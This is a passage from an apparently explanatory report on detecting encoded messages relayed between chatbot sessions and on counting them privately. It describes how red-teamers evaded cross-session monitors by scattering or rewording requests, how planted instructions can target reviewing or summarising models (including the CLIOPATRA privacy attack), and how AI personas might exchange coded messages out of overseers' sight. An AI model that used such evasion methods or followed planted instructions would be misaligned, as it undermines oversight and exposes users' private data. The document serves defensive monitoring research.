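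A million sessions form about 500 billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash, a method based on Broder's work, reduces each text to a short list of numbers:

1. Use a hash function to give every fragment a number that looks random.
2. Keep only the smallest number.
3. Repeat with other hash functions, for example 64 in all, and keep the smallest number from each.
4. Compare two texts by counting the positions at which their lists agree.

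This works because every fragment in the two texts combined is equally likely to get the smallest number. The lists agree at a position only if the fragment with the smallest number appears in both texts, so the probability of agreement is the Jaccard similarity. For the block with one changed character, about 58 of the 64 positions should agree. The standard error of the estimate is √(*J*(1 − *J*)/64), which is about 0.04 when *J* is 0.90.

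*SomaliWeb v1* (2026) used this method to remove near-duplicates from about 1.08 million Somali web documents. It divided each list into 16 bands of four numbers and selected two documents for an exact comparison only if they agreed on every number in at least one band. The probability of selecting a pair is

1 − (1 − *J*⁴)¹⁶

This probability is almost 1 for a similarity of 0.90, about 64% for 0.50, and about 1 in 600 for 0.10. A program can look up each band in an index, so it never has to compare every pair.

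Fingerprints need little storage. Broder estimated that a fingerprint of 100 to 200 samples needs 300 to 800 bytes, and he tested the approach on more than 30 million web pages. He also warned that containment estimates are unreliable for very short documents inside much longer ones. The encoding detector already picks out candidate blocks, so a provider can avoid this problem by fingerprinting each block separately from the surrounding prompt.

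### Check which way the text moved

In a relay, a block of encoded text first appears as the model's output in session A and later as the user's input in session B. Finding the same block in two sessions is therefore not enough to establish a relay. Users may have copied it from the same public post or software manual if it appears only as input in both sessions. If it appears only as output, the models may have produced it independently, as they would with the standard opening of a PNG image.

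A provider could draw each match as an arrow from the session that produced the text to the session that received it. A conversation like the one Lopez recorded would give arrows in both directions, with a new block each time. A popular seed would give many arrows out of one session and few or none back. The direction of the arrows helps distinguish conversation from publication, but it doesn't establish harm. A programmer who passes a faulty configuration file between two sessions until it works would also produce arrows in both directions.

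The provider can reduce accidental matches by filtering out fragments that occur in many unrelated accounts. It makes sense to keep these fragments on a separate list rather than delete them, because the filter would also remove a message that has spread widely.

### Search stored replies for reworded text

Fragment matching fails if the carrier or a model rewords the message. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a provider store every reply its model writes and search for the one most similar to a given text. The paper uses this search to recognise paraphrased AI-written text, but a provider could also use it to find the source of pasted text.

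In Krishna and colleagues' largest test, the search covered 15 million stored passages, with the cutoff set so that it wrongly matched 1% of human-written texts. It found 97.3% of the paraphrases of passages based on books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia. With only 1 million passages stored, it found 98.3% and 90.0%. They note that a popular service may answer millions of queries a day, so 15 million replies could be only a few days' traffic, and results on a full archive might be considerably worse.

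The search also worked poorly on short messages. It found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when it used only 20 tokens of text, and performance levelled off at about 50 tokens. The better of the two search methods compared the words in each text. It would need the decoded message, because it would treat a long Base64 block as a single word that appears nowhere else.

Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that storing ChatGPT's replies would take only 5 terabytes a month. Privacy is a harder problem than storage. If outsiders can submit text and learn whether a model wrote it, they can test guesses about other people's chats. A provider that runs the search only internally avoids this risk, but still has to keep a searchable copy of everything its model writes.

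### Share fingerprints between providers

A provider that hosts only one side of a relay can't search the other side's sessions, but two providers could exchange fingerprints without exchanging chats. Online platforms already share hashes of known child sexual abuse images, and each platform checks new uploads against the list without needing a copy of the images.

Chat text fits this model less well. There is broad agreement that abusive images belong on a shared list, but a coded greeting between two personas is usually legal, and companies might disagree about whether it is a problem. Fingerprints can also expose the text they stand for, because anyone with the list and the hash function can fingerprint a guessed sentence and check for a match. A secret key shared by the providers would stop outsiders from doing this, but the providers themselves could still test guesses.

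AI companies already have a channel for sharing some warnings. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information to detect competitors who collect a model's answers to copy its abilities. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary March 2025 agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities. *FMF Information Sharing* gives examples of such information, including possible threat actors and indicators of cyber threats.

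Model copying also shows why a provider may need to judge accounts together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that spread their traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Sharing information about an organised campaign against AI companies is much easier to justify than sharing fingerprints of text written by a lonely user's persona.

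### Group requests by purpose

Many abuse detectors examine only one session at a time. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), for example, sorts sessions into harmless use and eight kinds of abuse, using signals such as the number of refusals and the regularity of the user's requests. It leaves to later work a pattern that requires comparing accounts.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares each new request with earlier ones from other accounts:

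1. A language model scores the request, together with the conversation so far, from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
2. An embedding model converts the conversation into a list of numbers.
3. The monitor compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster of similar conversations. It adds the request to the nearest cluster and adjusts the centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

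The monitor measures closeness by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. To decide whether a cluster needs review, it adds the cluster's highest suspicion scores. Suppose it refuses any single request that scores above 0.8, and reviews a cluster when the top three scores total more than 1.5. If a cluster contained three requests from different accounts, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, each request would pass, but their total of 1.6 would trigger a review.

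Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation. Clio, an Anthropic system for usage statistics, groups stored chats in batches, which would be too slow and expensive for live decisions. Brown and colleagues' monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of requests, because it rarely called the model that reads several conversations together.

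They tested it by hiding split tasks in harmless traffic from coding and web agents. A task counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests, so the user might already have completed part of it. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the tasks at a false positive rate of 1.47%, while a monitor that judged one session at a time caught 55% at the same rate. In a stream of 27,200 harmless conversations, that rate means wrongly refusing a request in about 400 of them.

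With only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of the tasks at false positive rates between 2.35% and 3.09%. The single-session monitor caught 75.0% at 2.72%. Brown and colleagues report that the new monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, but these figures don't show that directly because the false positive rates differ between the two tests. A live service would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so its results could be worse than in either test.

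### What two months of testing changed

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. They could see its scores and clusters, and made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions. They found that different names and vocabulary could scatter related requests across neighbouring clusters, which delayed review. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms.

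Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to consult a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. They also removed duplicates from each cluster and gave the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries.

In testing, the monitor unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt across sessions and user IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but lengthening a single conversation beyond the first few thousand tokens made little difference. The result may also apply to relays, because people who pass around seeds and spores reuse variants of the same text and should leave similar traces.

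The design would give a low suspicion score to a persona's greeting or a doctrine of nonviolence, so clusters of such messages might never reach the threshold for review. A relay detector would need a different score, perhaps based on whether a message contains decoded text that another session produced. It should also decode messages before embedding them.

A relay detector should count duplicate blocks before discarding them, because an identical block in another session is the best evidence of copying. Clustering could group users who share an interest but haven't exchanged anything, such as a hundred people who ask about AI consciousness.

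### Keep a checklist for each user

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a system that tracks what a user has obtained from a model instead of how suspicious each request looks. Experts first list the parts that each kind of harmful project requires. For each session, a language model reads the assistant's replies and marks each listed part 1 if they supplied it and 0 if they didn't. The system then combines the user's sessions with the OR rule, so a part is marked 1 if any session supplied it.

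Suppose a project has five parts:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's session | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday's session | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday's session | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Combined by OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The user now has three of the five parts. If the cutoff is 60%, the system flags the account and can list those parts as the reason. Harmless sessions and repeat copies of a part don't add to the count.

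Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, including real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*), 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
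| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision here was calculated from its recall and F1 score. All the figures fit a test set with 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. If that was the split, Magnet caught 126 attacks, the separate judge caught 75, and the detector that read 20 messages caught 121, only five fewer than Magnet. Precision would be much lower in live traffic, where attacks are much rarer than in this test set.

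The test covered only two kinds of harm and assumed each attacker used one account. In a relay with two carriers, the assistant's replies in each account would contain only half of the exchange. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or IP address, which is subject to legal limits. Magnet also finds only projects that experts have listed in advance.

A provider could write a checklist for relays instead. It might record whether a session has:

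- produced a coded block;
- received a coded block that another session produced;
- answered in the same encoding;
- produced an answer that later entered the first session.

Someone debugging a configuration file could easily meet the first two conditions. All four together would be good evidence of a coded exchange, though not of a harmful one. Checking them would require the user's input as well as the assistant's replies, and Magnet reads only the replies.

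Isak and Dressman also propose tracking a user's state over time, to notice growing distress or a delusion that chats reinforce over weeks or months. They have not tested this, and the OR rule seems badly suited to it because it never clears a mark. That makes sense for a set of instructions, since someone who has obtained them still has them a month later. But distress can pass, and a user who had a terrible week in March would still be marked in September. Scores that fade with time would be fairer. The system would also have to distinguish a user's own beliefs from those of a character in a novel they are writing.

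### More context can make the judge worse

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested giving a capable model all of a user's sessions and asking whether anything is wrong. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, has two versions, each with 54 artificial scenarios. Of these, 26 contain an attack, 14 contain ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack. In the second version, a model reworded the attack sessions to make each one look harmless by itself.

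Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the judging in every case, but received different material:

| What the model read | Attacks found, first version | Attacks found after rewording | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions together | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

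When the model read all the sessions together, it raised fewer false alarms but found slightly fewer attacks than when it read each session separately. The longest scenario had about 133,000 tokens, well within the model's limit of a million. Azarafrooz concludes that the harmless messages diluted the evidence. The model did best when a program first selected the 50 most unusual messages.

The numbers are small, and Azarafrooz warns that they indicate only a direction, because the uncertainty around most of them is larger than the differences. All the models came from Anthropic, and nobody had tried to improve the prompts.

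Isak and Dressman are more sceptical of selecting messages, because an attacker can crowd out the important ones by repeating others. One detector they tested used this design and judged 20 messages. When they repeated one session's messages 25 times, that detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. With 15 repeats, however, the message-selecting detector did better than Magnet, at 71% against 62%. They selected fewer messages than Azarafrooz and chose them by a different rule, so their result does not directly contradict his.

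The false alarms on lookalikes are the most worrying result for relays. Even the best approach wrongly flagged three of the 14. Some lookalikes divide harmless instructions between agents that work in parallel, which is close to what people do when they copy unfinished work from one chat to another.

All three approaches caught both versions of an attack that builds up a persona over several sessions. In another attack, several agents coordinate without saying so. Both approaches that combined sessions missed the first version of this attack, and all three missed the reworded version. Each attack is a single scenario, but the coordination attack is closer to a relay than the persona attack is.

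Carried text can also influence the model that reviews it. Some CSTM-Bench attacks include instructions aimed at whichever model later reads the combined log. Brown and colleagues tell their reviewing model to treat all evidence as untrusted and never follow instructions in it. A relay detector needs the same precaution, because people write seeds to change how the next model behaves.

### Judge what the receiving model does

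A monitor can identify the right conversation and still flag it at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured this with about 6,200 simulated conversations between users and AI agents. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag comes after the agent has committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completes the harmful goal. The tasks it splits into parts stay within one conversation, so the benchmark cannot test links between sessions.

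The researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. With that limit, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the split tasks at some point, but the first flag came at the right time in only 14% to 50%. Nearly all the mistimed flags were too early. A relay detector that reacts to the first coded block would probably also flag too early, because that block could be the start of a relay or of an ordinary debugging session.

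Monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused to help. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful conversations up to the agent's first harmful step, then had the agent refuse. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies with most of the models tested.

Judging the agent's actions worked much better than looking for harmful intent when the harmful instructions came from outside the conversation, for example in an email that the agent opened. The researchers scored each monitor on how well it ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A monitor that read the whole conversation for signs of harmful intent scored 0.52. The same monitor scored 0.985 when told to judge the agent's current action instead.

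Relayed text also comes from outside the conversation, so the same approach may help. A provider could record whether the model in session B decodes the block, adopts the persona it describes and writes a coded answer for the user to carry back. If the model only explains what the block contains, or declines to continue in code, the provider has much less reason to act on the session, even though it contains the same block.

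## Measure how common it is without reading individual chats

Nobody has published a base rate for relays, and Lopez's rough guess covered only personas. Without a count, a provider doesn't know whether dozens of people or hundreds of thousands are involved, or whether the number is rising. It also can't estimate how many of the accounts its detector flags belong to programmers with configuration files. It makes sense to count relays before acting against anyone, and privacy-preserving telemetry can do some of the counting without an employee reading the chats.

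### How Clio turns chats into statistics

The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works in six steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details. A program adds simpler features, such as the number of turns.
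2. Clio computes an embedding of each answer, and a clustering algorithm groups the answers whose embeddings are close.
3. Clio drops every group that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or a small organisation.
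6. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages. It assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20. On a second set, about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. They estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

They also measured privacy on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the raw chats contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions. The ratings came from a model that had scored 98% on a separate test set.

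The accuracy figures are weak evidence about relays because each topic in the first test had nearly 1,000 chats on average, or 5% of the total, and relays are surely much rarer. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, and that it might miss misuse spread across requests to different models.

### Ask a narrow question

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and has begun letting outsiders design studies for it. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, but saw only the grouped results.

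Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) advises against using the groups to measure how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and small differences in wording can split one activity across several groups. Each conversation also goes into only one group, although roughly 10% cover more than one topic. If a user pastes a Base64 block halfway through a chat about homework, the whole chat may count as homework.

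The appendix recommends fixed categories for counting, with open-ended groups to show what each category contains. It also warns that a model forced to find a problem in every conversation will find one. "Did the user paste encoded text that they said came from another AI?", with "no" and "unclear" among the answers, would therefore be a better question than "What is the hidden message in this chat?", which assumes there is one. A program can also supply the answer, so a provider could use its encoding detector instead of relying on a small model to notice Base64.

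Flawed questions are hard to spot when nobody can read the chats. Anthropic's partners first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. A provider could add made-up examples of users carrying encoded text between sessions to a test set and check that it can find them with its question.

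### Whether the summaries leak

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, argue that systems like Clio can expose individual users. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 WildChat conversations and added artificial medical chats as targets. The attacker knew the target user's age, sex and one symptom. The attacker tried to make the user's illness appear in a group description by planting chats that resembled the target chat and contained instructions for the summarising models.

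When Claude models wrote the summaries, the better version of the attack identified 39% of the illnesses, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details alone. A more cautious version named an illness for only 17% of targets but was right every time. Among 100,000 chats, with an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version still exposed 2% of targets without error. Across four families of models, Clio's privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted an illness.

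Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider learns a study's dates only after it ends and the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic. Anthropic also gave the published groups to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who could not identify any user in two weeks. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance. Kairouz also helped develop a competing system with stronger guarantees, but this does not affect the measurements.

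The attack works only if the attacker can see the descriptions, so a provider that keeps them internal and publishes only a single number would avoid most of the risk from outsiders. But a summarising model might still follow the instructions in a relay's seed, even if nobody planted the seed to attack the statistics.

Distinctive wording in a group's description is another risk. The Imperial researchers linked one group to a popular open-source project because its description echoed the project's text. A description that echoed a seed could lead a reader to the Reddit thread where the seed appeared, and to the people who replied there.

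Other companies limit the free text instead. Annamalai and colleagues write that OpenAI's system sorts chats into preset categories and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. They think this reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't remove it, because an attacker could use fake accounts to reach the 100-user minimum.

### Add noise to the count

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about one person, even to someone who knows everything about everyone else. Take two datasets, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one person is missing from one of them. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

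Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

A small ε means strong privacy, because the results are then almost equally likely with and without that person. The δ allows for a very small chance that the limit fails, and it is zero in the example below.

Suppose a provider wants to publish the number of carriers in a month. Each user adds at most 1 to the count, however many blocks they paste. The provider adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and is symmetric around it. The scale of the noise is 1/ε, or 2 when ε = 0.5. The probability that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is *e*^(−ε*t*). For *t* = 6 this is *e*^(−3), or about 5%, so the noise stays within 6 in about 95% of releases.

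| True number of carriers | Published figure in 95% of releases |
|---|---|
| 0 | −6 to 6 |
| 3 | −3 to 9 |
| 40 | 34 to 46 |

A count of 40 is easy to distinguish from zero, but a count of 3 is not, because a true count of zero would also produce a figure of 3 or more about 11% of the time. With ε = 0.5, no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with a given person's data as without it, so nobody can learn much from the result about whether that person was a carrier.

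The noise doesn't grow with the number of users, so if the detector makes no mistakes, forty carriers are as visible among 100 million accounts as among 10,000. In practice, the detector's mistakes may matter far more than the noise. If it wrongly flagged one account in 1,000, it would add about 100,000 to the count for 100 million accounts.

Each repeated release weakens the privacy guarantee. If the same person could appear in 12 monthly counts, each with ε = 0.5, the total ε for the year is 6. To keep the yearly total at 0.5, the provider would have to give each month an ε of about 0.042. The noise would then change the count by up to about 72 in either direction in 95% of releases, so a monthly count of 40 could not be distinguished from noise. A provider with few carriers may have to choose between one good annual figure and a monthly trend.

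The guarantee also depends on what counts as a user. Someone with two accounts can add 2 to the count, which doubles the effective ε for that person.

### What privacy costs in summaries

Descriptions of what people do are harder to keep private than counts. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system like Clio with a differential privacy guarantee. The system adds noise when it chooses the centres of groups of conversations and measures the groups' sizes, and it skips groups whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes each group's description from the most common keywords alone.

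The second model never receives any conversations, so a planted instruction can't make it repeat them. But the description would omit a persona's invented vocabulary unless those words were on the list.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a million public conversations. The table shows the share of the simplified version's topics that Urania also found. Each value of ε is the total across all of Urania's steps.

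| Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Even the strictest setting protects privacy much less than the counting example does. At ε = 5, a result can be up to 148 times as likely with a conversation as without it. The guarantee also covers only one conversation, so a carrier with 50 sessions gets less protection.

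A model that judged the summaries preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because they were more concise. This preference is weak evidence that the private summaries are useful, since both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored them separately.

In Annamalai and colleagues' attack on Urania, the guesses were right 15% to 51% of the time at ε = 25, depending on the model, and 58% to 100% of the time at ε = 50. The noise protects people, but a system with a large enough ε can still leak.

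Google has since used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) describes a study of how people make images, in which the researchers could not view individual images or conversations.

Newer systems are designed to recover some of the lost detail. *CALLIOPE* (2026) drops the embeddings and builds its topics from the most common keywords. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want to answer and produces an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real data. For WildChat questions with a definite answer, answers based on this table were 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those from the best earlier private method.

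A system that discovers categories from the data can miss rare ones, possibly including relays, because their counts fall below the privacy threshold. Chen and colleagues address this in SHIP by having a model propose further categories from general knowledge. A provider could similarly add "encoded text from another AI" as a category in advance, in case too few people relay such text for the system to discover it, though the noise could still hide the count.

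### Count on the device or in sealed hardware

Differential privacy protects the published result, but the provider may still hold all the chats. Another approach keeps the raw data away from the provider's staff while a program does the counting.

In **federated analytics**, which Google introduced in 2020, each device analyses its own data and the company receives only combined results. In one method, each device adds a random number to its value, and the random numbers cancel out in the total. Suppose three phones hold the values 1, 0 and 1, and agree on the random numbers 7, −3 and −4, which sum to zero. The phones send 8, −3 and −3. No single message reveals a phone's value, but the messages add up to 2, the correct total. Real systems use more elaborate cryptography and must cope with phones that drop out.

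**Confidential federated analytics** moves the work to a server. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced the method, and *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works for data about generative AI. Devices encrypt and upload their data, and only approved programs inside a trusted execution environment can decrypt it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that shields its contents from the server's operator and can prove which program it is running.

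Google has deployed this with differential privacy in its Pixel Recorder app. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a related method for measuring how well safety classifiers work on Android phones while users' content stays on the device. Testing an encoding detector on chats that nobody may read is a similar problem.

The sealed hardware limits what a provider can run. According to slides from a June 2026 USENIX conference, Google's production system runs Gemma 3 4B, a small model, on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. Running models with more than 20 billion parameters is a significant challenge. To find new labels, the system uses ε = 1 for each user, which covers all of a user's data and is much stricter than Urania's settings.

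A small model could easily miss a message hidden in ordinary prose. Counting relays of visibly encoded text doesn't require a model, because a program can decode the blocks and compare their fingerprints. A provider could run that program in sealed hardware and release only a total with random noise added, so staff would never see which accounts matched.

Counting relays on users' devices could also cover those between two companies' chatbots, which neither company can see in full. A phone's operating system could detect when someone copies encoded text from one app and pastes it into another. But software that inspects everything people copy and paste would be a serious intrusion, and a count of relays hardly seems to justify it.

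### What happens to small groups

The privacy rules remove small groups of conversations, which may include those with relays. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a relay and the system drops groups of fewer than 50. A sample of 250,000 conversations would probably contain no relays. The provider would need to sample 50 million conversations to expect 50 with relays, and that would cost about $24,000 at the 2024 estimate.

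Running the encoding detector first and analysing only the chats it flags could save money. Tamkin and colleagues did something similar before the 2024 US elections, when they used a model to select political conversations for Clio. Filtering first helps if relays are a small share of a large number of chats, but not if only 30 people in the world are carrying coded text, because no sample would be large enough to show them.

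Clustering makes the problem worse because it can split the relays by topic. Sixty relays might form three groups of 20, about poetry, programming and AI consciousness, and Clio would drop all three as too small. Anthropic also plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, partly because of what the Imperial researchers found.

Lowering the minimum count for reporting exposes people, and even a withheld number may be easy to work out. If a provider reports that 99,997 of 100,000 users received no coded text and withholds the other figure, anyone can subtract to find that three users did. Adding noise to the figures prevents this, but it also hides those three users from the provider's analysts.

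Several uses survive these limits:

- **Trends.** A rise from 40 carriers to 90 would stand out from the noise, but a rise from 3 to 9 would not.
- **The effect of a model update.** Anthropic drew METR's sample from a period that spanned the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare usage before and after. The same design, with OpenAI's logs, could have tested Lopez's view that the update of 27 March 2025 set off the rise in personas.
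- **New encodings.** Private methods can find a word or format that nobody listed in advance, but only once enough people use it. They would miss a code that two personas invented for themselves.
- **Mistakes in a detector.** Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find harmless chats that Anthropic's safety classifiers were flagging, including job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A provider could learn in the same way what kinds of harmless text its encoding detector flags.

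Relays may be common even if the count is low, because the detector may miss most of them. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot establish that a behaviour is absent. People who want the phenomenon to look important could also inflate the count by creating accounts and pasting coded blocks into chats.

Differentially private statistics cannot identify a particular carrier, because the results must be almost the same whether or not that person is in the data. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Anthropic found many accounts this way that used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play, a pattern that a widely shared seed would also produce. Staff reviewed the accounts before removing them. Like the live clustering that Brown and colleagues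 tested, this use of Clio is surveillance of individual accounts, and a provider has to justify it separately from its statistics.

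## Count the false alarms, then set the threshold and the response

Once a provider moves from counting relays to acting on individual accounts, its mistakes affect particular people. The number of people affected depends mainly on how rare relays are, and the harm to them depends on how the provider responds.

### One day at a hypothetical service

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 is a relay that the provider would want to act on. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

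The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 relays of concern. It also flags 1% of the other 99,999,000 conversations, which is about a million, so its precision is 900 out of roughly 1,000,900, or 0.09%.

For a base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the general formula is

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is this small, better recall hardly improves precision. A detector that caught all 1,000 relays would raise precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 0.9%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 9 in a million. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* concludes that the false alarm rate also limits what software that looks for break-ins to computer systems can do, and that the rate it needs may be unattainably low.

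If a second check had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would keep 810 of the 900 real relays and about 10,000 of the million false alarms, for a precision of 7.5%. At five minutes per case, human review of what remained would take about 900 hours a day, the full working day of 113 people. Without the second check, it would take more than 83,000 hours a day.

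### When both checks make the same mistakes

Two checks for encoded text are unlikely to be independent. If the first looks for long Base64 strings and the second is a model that marks text it can't read as suspicious, both will flag a configuration file that contains a security key.

The next table shows how quickly this reduces the benefit, assuming that the second check repeats a given share of the first check's false alarms and flags 1% of the rest. Every row has the same 810 real relays.

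| Share of false alarms always repeated | False alarms left per day | Precision | Hours of review per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 7.5% | 900 |
| 10% | 109,000 | 0.7% | 9,200 |
| 50% | 505,000 | 0.16% | 42,200 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 83,400 |

Even a 10% overlap leaves about eleven times as many false alarms as independent checks would, so a provider gains more from a second check that uses different evidence than from a slightly more accurate version of the first.

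Jailbreak filters provide some evidence for this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined a probe of the protected model's internal activity with a separate classifier model. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's and classifier's scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and the mixed pair stopped more attacks. Because the data consisted of attacks, the result applies to missed attacks, and false alarms on harmless traffic might overlap more. For relays, a natural combination would be a text match showing that the block came from another session and a judgement of what the receiving model did with it.

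Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is too costly when intruders are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting time. In the hypothetical service, requiring a third independent flag would leave 729 real relays and about 100 false alarms, a precision of 88%. But a programmer who pastes configuration files every day will set off the same alarm every day, so repeated flags from one account should count for little unless they rest on different kinds of evidence.

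### What live systems achieve

Published figures from live traffic come from filters for other kinds of misuse. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest version on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment", a trial run alongside the live service. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which means fewer than one in a hundred of those queries were flagged for refusal. The first stage can pass on this many queries because its mistakes only use some extra computing.

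The 0.05% includes correct flags as well as false alarms, so the false positive rate can hardly be higher than that. If a relay detector matched that rate at 90% recall, the hypothetical service would catch 900 real relays a day and get about 50,000 false alarms, a precision of 1.8%. The comparison is generous because Cunningham and colleagues counted queries rather than conversations, and a conversation with ten queries gives a filter ten chances to raise a false alarm.

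An earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reported that the first version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 refusals. The new design explains at most part of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, because Cunningham and colleagues' implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one. The final version mainly reduced the computation needed and improved resistance to jailbreaks.

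Some newer safeguards are stricter because providers sometimes accept more false alarms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A classifier that Anthropic added later that month blocked one reported jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

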